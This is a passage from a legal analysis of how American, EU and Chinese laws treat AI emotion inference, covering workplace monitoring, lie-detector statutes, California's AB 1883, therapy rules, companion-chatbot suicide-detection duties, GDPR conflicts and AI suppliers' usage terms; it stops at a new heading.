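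The act does not cover the words in a transcript, but the software that produced the transcript may have made a voiceprint to separate the speakers. The worker could sue over the voiceprint. If she won, she would receive the same $1,000 whether the company had used the transcript to judge her mood or had only filed it.

### Wiretap claims over calls and chats

Plaintiffs can also sue under wiretap laws, which protect the content of a conversation and don't require biometric data. They most often use the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. Section 631 forbids reading a communication in transit, or trying to learn its "contents or meaning", without the consent of everyone taking part. A plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation. Federal wiretap law is usually less useful to plaintiffs because it generally requires the consent of only one participant, and the company in the conversation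 can give it.

That company is also not eavesdropping when it listens to its own conversation, so plaintiffs tend to argue that its software supplier is an uninvited third party. Some judges treat the supplier as a tool of the company, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Others treat it as a third party if it is merely able to use them that way.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, decided in February 2025, a federal court in California applied the second test to AI in call centres. The plaintiffs had telephoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu. They alleged that, without their knowledge, Google's software monitored and transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it only provided a tool to its business customers, and that its terms barred it from training its models on their data without permission.

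Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its AI models. Whether Google had done so didn't matter at this stage. Her decision didn't establish that Google had broken the law, and a judge who preferred the first test could have dismissed the claim.

The same reasoning could apply to a shop whose chatbot runs on an outside supplier's general-purpose model. A customer types that she is exhausted, and the supplier's servers process her message as she sends it. She may have a claim if the supplier could use the message for its own purposes and she hasn't agreed to its involvement. The claim wouldn't depend on whether the model labelled her "likely depressed" or only looked up the price of a blanket, because the wrong is the interception. A shop that ran the model on its own servers would largely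 avoid the problem.

Section 631 covers messages in transit, so analyzing a chat live is legally riskier than analyzing stored messages. An employer who exports last month's chat log and uses a model to rate everyone's mood has probably not intercepted anything.

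## Laws that restrict the inference whatever the data

An employer who exports last month's chat log and has a model rate everyone's mood avoids the biometric privacy laws and probably the wiretap laws. The employer can still break a source-neutral rule, which restricts the inference itself, whatever data it is based on. Such rules tend to cover a single setting, such as hiring, app-based work or therapy, so a worker's protection depends on where and for whom they work.

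### Lie detectors and job interviews

The oldest of these laws restrict tests of honesty. A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating, and an examiner takes signs of stress as evidence of lying. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring or suggesting that employees or applicants take a lie detector test. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and "any other similar device" whose results are used to judge a person's honesty.

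An employer that used software to label applicants "deceptive" from the sound of their voices would probably break this law. The law doesn't cover the label "frustrated", because a frustrated person may be honest. It also seems not to cover judging honesty from typed answers. The Department of Labor's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", and a language model that rates an applicant's answers is arguably scoring such a test by machine.

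Section 637.3 of California's Penal Code sets a similar rule for everyone, not only employers. It forbids examining a person's "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to decide whether they are telling the truth, unless they have agreed in writing beforehand. Someone harmed by a violation can claim at least $1,000. The rule covers only voice analysis, so it would not apply to software that judged the same person's honesty from a transcript.

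Massachusetts has the lie-detector law that matters most for text. It forbids employers to give employees or applicants a lie detector test, and its definition covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to help detect deception or to form an opinion about someone's honesty. An employer there who asks a language model whether an applicant's written answers are truthful runs a real risk of breaking this law. The employer could argue that the statute refers to an "examiner" who uses or interprets the results, and that a recruiter glancing at a score is not an examiner. But somebody has to act on the score, and it would be odd if the law protected applicants less because the employer didn't use an expert.

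Brendan Baker sued CVS, the pharmacy chain, under the Massachusetts law after applying for a job there in 2021. He had answered interview questions on video through HireVue's software. According to his complaint, technology from Affectiva, an emotion recognition company, analysed his facial expressions, eye contact and voice, and CVS used the interview to judge applicants' integrity. Massachusetts requires every job application to carry a notice that lie detector tests are illegal, and Baker said that CVS's application had no such notice.

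In *Baker v. CVS Health* (2024), CVS argued that applicants can't sue over a missing notice and that Baker had suffered no real injury. The federal court in Massachusetts disagreed and let the case continue. It did not decide whether a scored video interview is a lie detector test, and the two sides settled later that year. Baker's argument depended on the interview's questions about integrity. An employer who asked only about teamwork and scored applicants for enthusiasm would have a much better defence, because that would mean judging their feelings without assessing their honesty.

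### Couriers and drivers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of these workers. The article also forbids platforms to process any personal data to infer such a state. A platform therefore may not create a mood score or use one created by another company.

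Article 7 is wider than the AI Act's workplace ban in several ways. The relevant provisions don't mention biometric data, so they cover a courier's typed messages. "Psychological state" plainly includes stress and probably includes attention, which the Commission could bring under the AI Act only by stretching the meaning of "emotion". Article 7 has no exception for medical or safety reasons. It protects the self-employed as well as employees, and it applies from the start of recruitment.

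It may even be too broad. Suppose a courier writes to the app's support assistant that she is furious because it has sent her to a closed restaurant for the third time. Her message is personal data about her emotional state. Article 7 also applies to automated systems that support decisions affecting platform workers "in any manner", which could include an assistant that decides whether to pay her for the wasted trip. Read literally, the article might forbid the assistant to process her complaint. A court would more likely distinguish between processing what a courier chooses to say about her feelings and inferring her mood, but the article doesn't make that distinction.

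Data protection authorities enforce Article 7 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Where a government missed that date, a courier normally can't rely on the directive against a private platform and has to use the GDPR instead.

The directive gives this protection to the courier who writes to support but not to the employee of the same company who answers her, because he isn't doing platform work. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work) for all workers, including a ban on processing data about their emotional, psychological or neurological states. The Commission may decline such a request if it gives reasons. The Commission had already begun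 consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act that could cover the subject, and planned to propose the act by the end of 2026.

### How California's ban lost its biometric limit

California's Assembly Bill 1883 covers ordinary employment. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, note that other states have workplace surveillance laws but that California's stands out for naming emotion detection. The bill at first applied only to inferences from particular sources of data, but this changed in later versions, which the news organisation CalMatters tracks.

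As introduced by Assembly member Isaac Bryan in February 2026, the bill would have banned surveillance tools that incorporated "emotion recognition technology". It defined this as AI that analyses a worker's "biometric data and physical state", and listed facial expressions, vocal intonation, gait, heart rate and skin conductance. The ban would not have covered a tool that scored only the words in a chat.

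On 13 April Bryan deleted that definition. The new version forbade employers to use surveillance tools to infer "an individual's emotional state". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) describes this as a move towards "largely technology neutral language" and presents it as a concession to employers, who could keep their cameras and software and would lose only certain uses of them. But the change also widened the bill's restriction on emotion inference, which no longer depended on the kind of data used.

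In July the Senate's version banned any surveillance tool with AI "capable of" recognising or inferring emotional states. Nearly all general-purpose models can judge a mood from a message if someone asks, so an employer might have broken the law by adding an ordinary assistant to the company chat. On 21 August the Senate replaced "capable of" with "for", so the ban in the final text depends on what the employer uses the AI for. However, a legislative summary of that version still contains the words "capable of", which a worker's lawyer might try to exploit.

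The statute does not limit the ban to predictions that use biometric data, though some press coverage says it does. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a ban on predicting a worker's emotional state "by using their biometric data". An employer could point out that the bill's supporters spoke almost entirely about faces, voices and heart rates, and that Bryan's own examples still described emotion recognition as biometric in August. This is weak evidence, because the legislature removed the biometric condition from the text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also considered written communication, since its analysis describes Teramind, a monitoring product that can alert employers to a "toxic" tone or language.

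### Which tools and whose feelings

Section 1580's definition of a surveillance tool lists employees' "communications" alongside their biometrics, so it is hard to argue that the law covers only data about the body. Local governments that opposed the bill complained that the definition included Teams and Slack, and they were probably right about that. A company chat that automatically labels a support worker "frustrated, 0.8" is a surveillance tool that uses AI for a purpose that section 1581 forbids.

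It is less clear whether the ban covers a manager who copies an employee's messages into a separate chatbot. He could argue that neither program is a surveillance tool that uses AI to judge emotions, because the company chat collects her messages without inferring anything and the chatbot receives only what he pastes into it. She could reply that the chatbot collects her communications as soon as he pastes them in, or that the two programs together form a "system". Her reading fits the law's purpose better, because otherwise an employer could avoid the ban by using separate programs to collect messages and infer emotions. But a court might hesitate to treat asking a chatbot a single question as surveillance.

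The law doesn't define "emotional state" or give examples. HR Dive mentions Patty, an assistant in Burger King employees' headsets that detects phrases associated with friendliness. Patty would not be inferring an emotional state if it only counted how often a cashier said "thank you", but it would be if it reported that she seemed irritable. Much workplace software falls somewhere in between. Bryan gave Cogito's software as an example of what the bill should stop. It monitored call-centre workers at the insurers MetLife and Humana for a happy and receptive tone and told supervisors who had needed the most prompting. Cogito could argue that sounding happy is part of the job and that the software judges only how workers sound, not how they feel. That argument would probably fail, because legislators had this example before them when they voted.

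Section 1581 applies to AI used "on employees", but it refers to the emotional state of "an individual". A tool that only alerts staff that a caller is angry seems legal, because the employer is using it on the customer. An employer who uses the same tool to rank workers by how angry their callers become is arguably using AI on employees to recognise an individual's emotions. The EU's ban apparently doesn't cover such a ranking.

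Only employees have this protection. The Senate removed independent contractors in August, and applicants don't fit the definition of an employee as "a person employed by an employer". An earlier definition of "employer" mentioned control over "access to work or job opportunities", but the current one doesn't. As far as this law is concerned, a Californian company may therefore score an applicant's enthusiasm, but must stop when she starts work. Agency staff are better protected, because the law also binds labour contractors and the companies that hire through them. It also covers public employers, including cities and the University of California.

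### The safety clause

Under section 1581(b), an employer may still use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if it falls outside the ban in subdivision (a). Lawyers disagree about this clause. Tobey and colleagues treat safety as an exception to the ban, so an employer could infer emotions for safety reasons. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) read the clause as allowing tools for safety or other purposes only if they don't do what subdivision (a) forbids.

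The second reading would leave the clause without effect, which courts try to avoid, because the ban never covered tools that don't infer emotions or collect neural data. The drafts are also evidence against that reading. Until July, the clause protected safety tools only if they contained no AI that made inferences from emotions, and the Senate deleted that condition. The clause therefore seems to create a real exception to the ban.

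California's clause is also loosely drafted. The European Commission interprets the AI Act's safety exception as requiring a specific danger and strictly necessary monitoring, while California's has no such test. It would easily cover a stress alarm for a worker at an industrial saw. But an employer might also claim that he scores every chat message for anger to prevent workplace violence. If courts accepted that claim, almost any employer could keep almost any tool, so courts will probably want evidence that safety is the actual purpose. An employer who also used the scores in performance reviews would find that hard to show.

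Section 1583 contains a separate exemption for developing aircraft or products for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where a federal statute, regulation or binding contract covers the operation and the tool is reasonably necessary to comply. A defence company whose contract required it to watch engineers for signs of distress might qualify for those engineers, but it could not use the exemption for its canteen staff.

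### Penalties and who can collect them

California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) confirms the start date of 1 January 2027. It advises employers to ask vendors of call-monitoring and camera software whether any features score "sentiment" or "engagement", and to turn off any that do for employees.

Under section 1582, an employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation, but the section doesn't specify how to count violations. Barnes & Thornburg warn that the total could grow quickly if courts count by employee, use or incident. For an employer who scored 200 people on 250 working days, the maximum would be $500 if the tool counted as one violation, $100,000 if each employee did, and $25 million if each daily score did. The first version of the bill set the penalty "per employee for each violation",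 but Bryan deleted "per employee" in April, which gives employers an argument for the lower figures. Illinois had the same problem with its biometric privacy law until the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and lawyers' fees. In August the Senate changed "shall" to "may", so the commissioner is no longer required to act. Legislative staff estimated that enforcement would cost about $2.5 million a year. They also noted that the commissioner's office mainly deals with wages and retaliation, so the work would be unfamiliar.

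It is less clear whether the worker herself can sue. Earlier versions of AB 1883 let workers and their unions sue, but the Senate removed that right on 13 August. Yet section 1582 still provides that "an employee" may recover the penalty. California's Private Attorneys General Act also lets employees sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties under the Labor Code and keep a share of the money. AB 1883 is now part of that code. An employer would argue that the legislature can't have meant to remove private lawsuits and leave them available by another route, but the legislature could have excluded AB 1883 from that act and didn't. Fear of such suits may change employers' behaviour more than the commissioner will.

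### What employers feared

Business groups accepted that the law should limit some uses of emotion inference but opposed a general ban. They wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help, suspicious people on the premises, and inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Local governments worried about their ability to deal with threats of violence and objected that some of the technologies in the bill "conjure images from science fiction".

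The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that companies already sell these products, whether or not they work. One of its examples was a headband for mine workers that measures alertness from brain waves and lets the employer see the data. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that employers could do everything on their list by other means.

Oakland Privacy has the stronger argument on most of the examples. Software can detect hard braking without inferring that the driver is angry, and it can detect a scream by its volume and pitch. It can flag an insult in a chat without inferring the writer's mood. The objection is stronger for products that combine these functions. The California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), written in May, warned that an employer could face enforcement over a security camera whose AI can detect a person's "unease". Because the law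 now depends on how the AI is used, an employer who never uses that function has a good defence, but a guard who responds to the camera's alerts about nervous colleagues will need the safety clause.

Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that emotion software may misread people from other cultures and label ordinary speech "aggressive". They also feared that employers would use it against organising. They cited Perceptyx, a company that said it could build a "union vulnerability index" from employee surveys and other information. The Senate dropped a ban on inferring that workers are engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising, so under the final version of AB 1883 employers may predict support for a union if they don't infer anyone's emotions to do it. The EU's platform directive forbids both inferring emotions and predicting union support.

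Some evidence suggests that employers lose less from such a ban than they fear. The Senate privacy committee's analysis cites research at Cornell University in which people monitored by AI complained more, produced less and were more inclined to quit than people supervised by humans. The effect was weaker when the organisation presented the monitoring as a way to help them develop. That finding is a stronger argument for banning scores that reach a manager than for banning private coaching, which the European Commission's guidelines allow and AB 1883 doesn't mention.

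### Other American bills

California's Senate Bill 947, which limits automated dismissals, may contain a second ban. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* reports that a draft forbade employers to use automated systems that predict or infer a worker's emotional state. California Employment Law Report still lists such a ban in its summary of the bill the legislature passed, but Tobey and colleagues don't mention it in theirs. Whether the ban remains matters to workers because SB 947 lets them sue, though its rules start only on 1 July 2027.

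Congress has not passed a general law limiting emotion inference. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and related information that can reveal mental states. It would not itself forbid any inference.

### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which restricts AI in psychotherapy. A licensed professional may not allow AI to "detect emotions or mental states", make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft treatment plans if the professional reviews and approves them, but the ban on detecting emotions has no such exception. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

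The ban applies to any kind of data, so a therapist may not have a model judge a client's mood from her voice, her face or the diary she keeps between sessions. The act lets therapists use AI to prepare records, with the client's written consent if it records or transcribes the session. Software that writes down the client's statement "I've been anxious all week" has not detected an emotion, but if it adds "client appeared anxious", it has done what the act forbids, even if the therapist agrees and signs the note. A careful therapist would have to configure the software to record only what the client said, and add such observations herself.

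This part of the act binds licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, but not the companies that supply general-purpose models. Another part forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it, so a company can't sell a chatbot as a therapist. But a therapist may not use a model to judge whether a client sounds depressed, while a chatbot running on the same model may tell the client that he does, as long as its maker doesn't present it as therapy. The legislature may have thought that people give more weight to a judgement from a professional's office, but the rule stops the person best able to correct a model's wrong guess from asking for one.

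California nearly adopted a milder version. Its Senate Bill 903 would have let AI detect emotions or mental states if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result, according to CalMatters. TechNet, a trade group, objected that this put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools that help patients reach care sooner (Canadian Lawyer, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The objection has some merit because the state is short of therapists, but a false label at intake could send a patient to the wrong treatment. The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1883.

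## Laws that require chatbots to notice distress

New York requires companies that offer AI companions to try to detect whether users are thinking of suicide, whereas Illinois bars therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states that require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine start in 2027. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year.

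New York and California require a response only when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chinese regulators considered a much broader duty, to assess every user's emotions and dependence on the product.

### What New York and California require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The law, as recorded in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as AI that detects and interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it explicitly mentions text and sentiment analysis. But it uses the term only to describe technology that AI companions may use, so it neither forbids nor requires emotion recognition in general.

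The duty itself is narrower, covering only suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. An operator must make "reasonable efforts" to detect these and must then refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The app must respond if a user types that she has chosen a day to die, but it doesn't have to if she only sounds sadder than last month. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

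California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar rule. Its text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars a chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for referring them to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must detect such messages to comply, although the provision doesn't use the word "detect". Users injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is higher.

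From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, without including any personal information. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Legislature analysed, would have required them to report how often they detected suicidal ideation. Under the change, operators will not have to count cases in which they detect suicidal ideation but make no referral.

Neither law is limited to one kind of data, so a user can express a wish to die by typing or by speaking, though a flat tone of voice alone would hardly count. Words therefore matter more than tone under these laws, whereas under the AI Act a system can qualify as an emotion recognition system by analyzing tone but not words. Software can't rely on a list of words, because "this meeting is killing me" is not a crisis and "I won't be a burden much longer" may be. It has to infer the writer's state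 of mind to judge what she means.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions the user didn't prompt, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, so a general-purpose assistant that never asks such questions unprompted arguably falls outside the law, even if users regularly confide in it.

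California defines a companion chatbot as one that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts business and productivity bots only if they are used for nothing else. Most general-purpose assistants with a memory would probably qualify as companions. Tobey and colleagues explain that the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader because they cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

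All the states except Hawaii exempt chatbots used for business purposes. A support worker who types "I can't go on" to her employer's internal assistant may therefore get no referral, although a companion app would have to give her one.

### China's draft and its final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft rules, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), published on 27 December, would have required far more inference. Article 11 required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product while protecting their privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. This duty would have applied even to users who had never mentioned self-harm. If a user clearly spoke of suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation.

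Five Chinese agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must identify safety risks promptly and respond to extreme emotions with calming words and encouragement to seek help. If a user's life is in danger or the user is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The final text omits the draft's general duty to assess emotions and its requirement that a human take over.

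It still expects providers to notice excessive dependence. In City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of such dependence, and Article 18 requires a pop-up reminder once they find signs of it. A provider would have a weak argument that it has to act only on dependence it happens to notice, because a provider that never looks for dependence can hardly claim to be able to warn of it.

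In China, fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000, or New York's maximum for two days) if a violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also stop the service.

The measures cover only ongoing emotional interaction and exclude work assistants and customer service. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing for recognising such interaction under the draft. A conversation would qualify if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotion, the recognised emotion affects the reply, and the system uses a structured empathetic style. An assistant set up to detect frustration and adapt its answers would meet the first two. Under the final text, however, one sympathetic reply would probably not count as "ongoing" interaction.

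The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures use too simple a test of who is vulnerable, and propose that the test also consider a person's mental condition. Providers would then have to find out more about users' mental health to decide whom to protect.

### What providers detect

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates what share of the company's users show signs of serious distress. Platformer converted the estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

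| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The three groups overlap.

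OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the features of such conversations, had outside mental health experts review them, and used them to estimate how often the signs appear. The figures describe what people typed, and no clinician diagnosed the users. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

The emotional attachment figure is the most relevant to the Chinese rules. It shows that a provider of a general-purpose model can look for dependence in ordinary chats, as OpenAI did without being legally required to.

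When ChatGPT detects acute distress, OpenAI can send the conversation to a model that reasons for longer before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (September 2025). In OpenAI's October tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time by automated grading, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower. Experts who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. This disagreement will make it harder to comply with Oregon's law, which requires "clinical best practices" for users who remain suicidal after a referral.

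### Finding a legal basis in Europe

If a companion app in the EU labels a user "suicidal intent" because of what she typed, that label is probably health data under Article 9 of the GDPR, as "shows signs of depression" would be. Deleting the label immediately doesn't avoid Article 9, because producing it already counts as processing.

A company based in Berlin that offers an AI companion to people in New York must follow both New York's law and the GDPR, which applies to its processing wherever its users live. An American company can often apply the two sets of rules separately, one to users in New York and the other to users in Europe. The Berlin company also can't cite New York's law as its legal basis for processing, because the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or member state law.

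Explicit consent is the most realistic exception to Article 9. An adult choosing a companion app is freer to refuse than a worker whose employer wants to monitor her. But the Berlin company would have to turn away New Yorkers who refused, which could make the consent of those who agreed look forced. The company could answer that detection is necessary because it can't legally offer them the service without it. Even users who had validly consented could withdraw their consent at any time, perhaps when detection mattered most.

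The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It might cover an emergency in which a user has stopped responding, but not the routine screening of everyone's messages. The exception for health care requires a professional bound by secrecy, and most companion apps don't have one. The proposed exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems incidentally wouldn't cover the screening, because the apps look for signs of suicidal intent on purpose.

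EU or national legislators could resolve this by requiring chatbots to detect distress, since Article 9 of the GDPR allows processing of sensitive data for a substantial public interest if a law provides suitable safeguards. Such a law would give companies a firmer legal basis than consent and could also limit what data they keep.

A milder version of the conflict exists between two Washington State laws. From 2027, the state's chatbot law will require operators to detect suicidal thoughts. Operators can argue that the state's health data law lets them do this without consent, because detection is necessary to provide the companion chatbot the user asked for.

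### How long to keep the record

New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243 don't require companies to record who was in distress. An app can detect a message that signals distress, show the hotline number and discard the label. In California it must also count its referrals, but it doesn't need to record names. Discarding the label fits the GDPR's rule that a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires.

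Other American rules require operators to keep track of users' distress for longer. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and an operator can only recognise repeated signs if it knows about the earlier ones. A bill summarised by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) would make a chatbot pause after two credible crisis expressions within 72 hours, so the operator would have to keep track of the first for up to three days.

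California's Adam's Law goes much further for children. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties start in July 2027. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must preserve for at least three years the conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm if it has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats.

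Keeping the conversations for three years is hard to justify under the GDPR if the only purpose is to show a hotline number. The Berlin company would have a better argument if it kept them as evidence, because Article 9 has an exception for legal claims and Adam's Law lets harmed children and their parents sue.

New York, by contrast, has restricted the information a chatbot can use to notice distress in minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, described in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session. Suppose a 15-year-old writes about suicide on Monday and on Wednesday types only "thanks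 for everything, goodbye". Wednesday's message is alarming mainly because of Monday's, which the chatbot could not use. California's limits on chatbot memory make an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's bill has none.

The bill leaves the 2025 detection law in place, but it forbids chatbots from asking minors unprompted emotional questions, and the 2025 law defines an AI companion partly by its asking such questions. Read literally, the 2025 law would not cover a chatbot that stopped asking them, so it would not require that chatbot to detect a child's suicidal thoughts. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this result, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid it.

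### Other uses of the record

Neither SB 243 nor New York's 2025 law restricts how a company later uses what it detects. An operator that labelled an adult "suicidal" could use the label to choose her advertisements without breaking either law. Other laws may prohibit this, such as Washington's health data law or the federal ban on deceptive practices. Under the GDPR, consent to detection for safety would not cover advertising.

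Adam's Law forbids operators to sell a child's personal information from the chatbot or use what the child says about herself to target advertising, and it limits other uses to a short list of purposes. China's measures forbid providers to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent, and they normally forbid passing conversations to third parties.

### False alarms and silence

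Because suicidal users are a small minority, even an accurate detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are suicidal, a detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. About seven in eight alerts would be false. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases.

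How much a false alarm matters depends on what the operator does next. Showing a hotline number to a user who was joking does little harm, while missing a real crisis could lead to a death, so New York and California can reasonably accept many false alarms. Messaging a parent or emergency contact is more serious because it tells someone else that the user may be suicidal, and the message can't be taken back. Adam's Law accordingly requires a "credible and imminent threat" before an operator must do more than refer the child to help. Even then, the operator can offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, and it need not notify a parent if that would put the child in serious danger.

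Critics can also object that these laws turn private conversations into monitored ones. Companies can reply that the model already has to process every message to answer it, so a check for suicidal intent exposes nothing more. That reply holds as long as the company doesn't store the result, have staff read the chat or alert someone else. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who objects to China's proposed human takeover because a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

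People who expect an alert may also stop confiding. Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be told about a risk to their safety. The warning is fair, but teenagers who most fear their parents' reaction may then say nothing or switch to a chatbot that doesn't check for such risks. Referring them to help without telling their parents gives them less reason to do either, but leaves the parents unaware of the danger.

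## Emotion inference from text by general-purpose models: six cases

A company that wants to score its callers' emotions usually buys software made for that purpose, and the seller advertises it as such. With a general-purpose model, an employer can create an emotion-scoring feature itself by typing "rate how frustrated each person in this chat is, from 0 to 1", and can stop using it the same afternoon. The feature won't appear in the supplier's manual, so an inspector would have to look for it in the employer's prompts.

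The same product may also accept speech. A manager who pastes in a transcript can later upload the recording and ask the same question. In the EU, using the recording can be banned even when using the transcript is legal.

Some of the six cases below can be decided from the plain text of a statute. Others depend on a regulator's interpretation, which a court could reject, and the rest are open.

### What the suppliers' terms forbid

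The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids customers to use the company's services to infer an individual's emotions at work or in education, unless there is a medical or safety need. The clause closely resembles the EU's ban, but it isn't limited to biometric data or to Europe. An employer in Chicago who scores typed messages with ChatGPT may comply with Illinois's biometric privacy law and still break OpenAI's terms.

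OpenAI's customer help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, also lists inferring emotions at work or in education among the uses the Act prohibits. It follows the wording of Article 5(1)(f) but doesn't mention that the European Commission limits the ban to inference from biometric data. A customer who read only that page would conclude that EU law bans scoring chat messages for emotion in those settings.

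Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers every setting, not only work and education. It forbids building or supporting "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, and again it makes an exception for medical or safety reasons and is not limited to biometric data. It allows analysis that people have agreed to, consumer apps that a user has opted in to, and aggregated or anonymised analysis, unless somebody uses these for a prohibited purpose. An employer could have every worker sign a form and argue that they had agreed, but under the GDPR those signatures would rarely count as freely given consent.

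Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention emotions. It forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and it requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights, for example in employment.

A worker generally can't enforce any of these terms, because they are part of a contract between the supplier and its customer. The supplier can cut the customer off, but only if it notices the breach, and a request to judge the tone of a few messages looks much like a request for help with a reply. An employer who runs a downloadable model on its own computers may have no supplier monitoring how it is used.

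The terms also affect who has duties under the AI Act, since a provider can keep a high-risk use out of its system's intended purpose by consistently excluding it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), broad disclaimers and generic exclusions won't be enough. OpenAI's clause on emotions is specific, so it should count as an exclusion for work and education. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot defines its intended purpose. The Act gives that role to the provider, but the result is often the same in practice, because a customer who adds a high-risk use can become the provider under Article 25.

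### A voice product that responds to emotion

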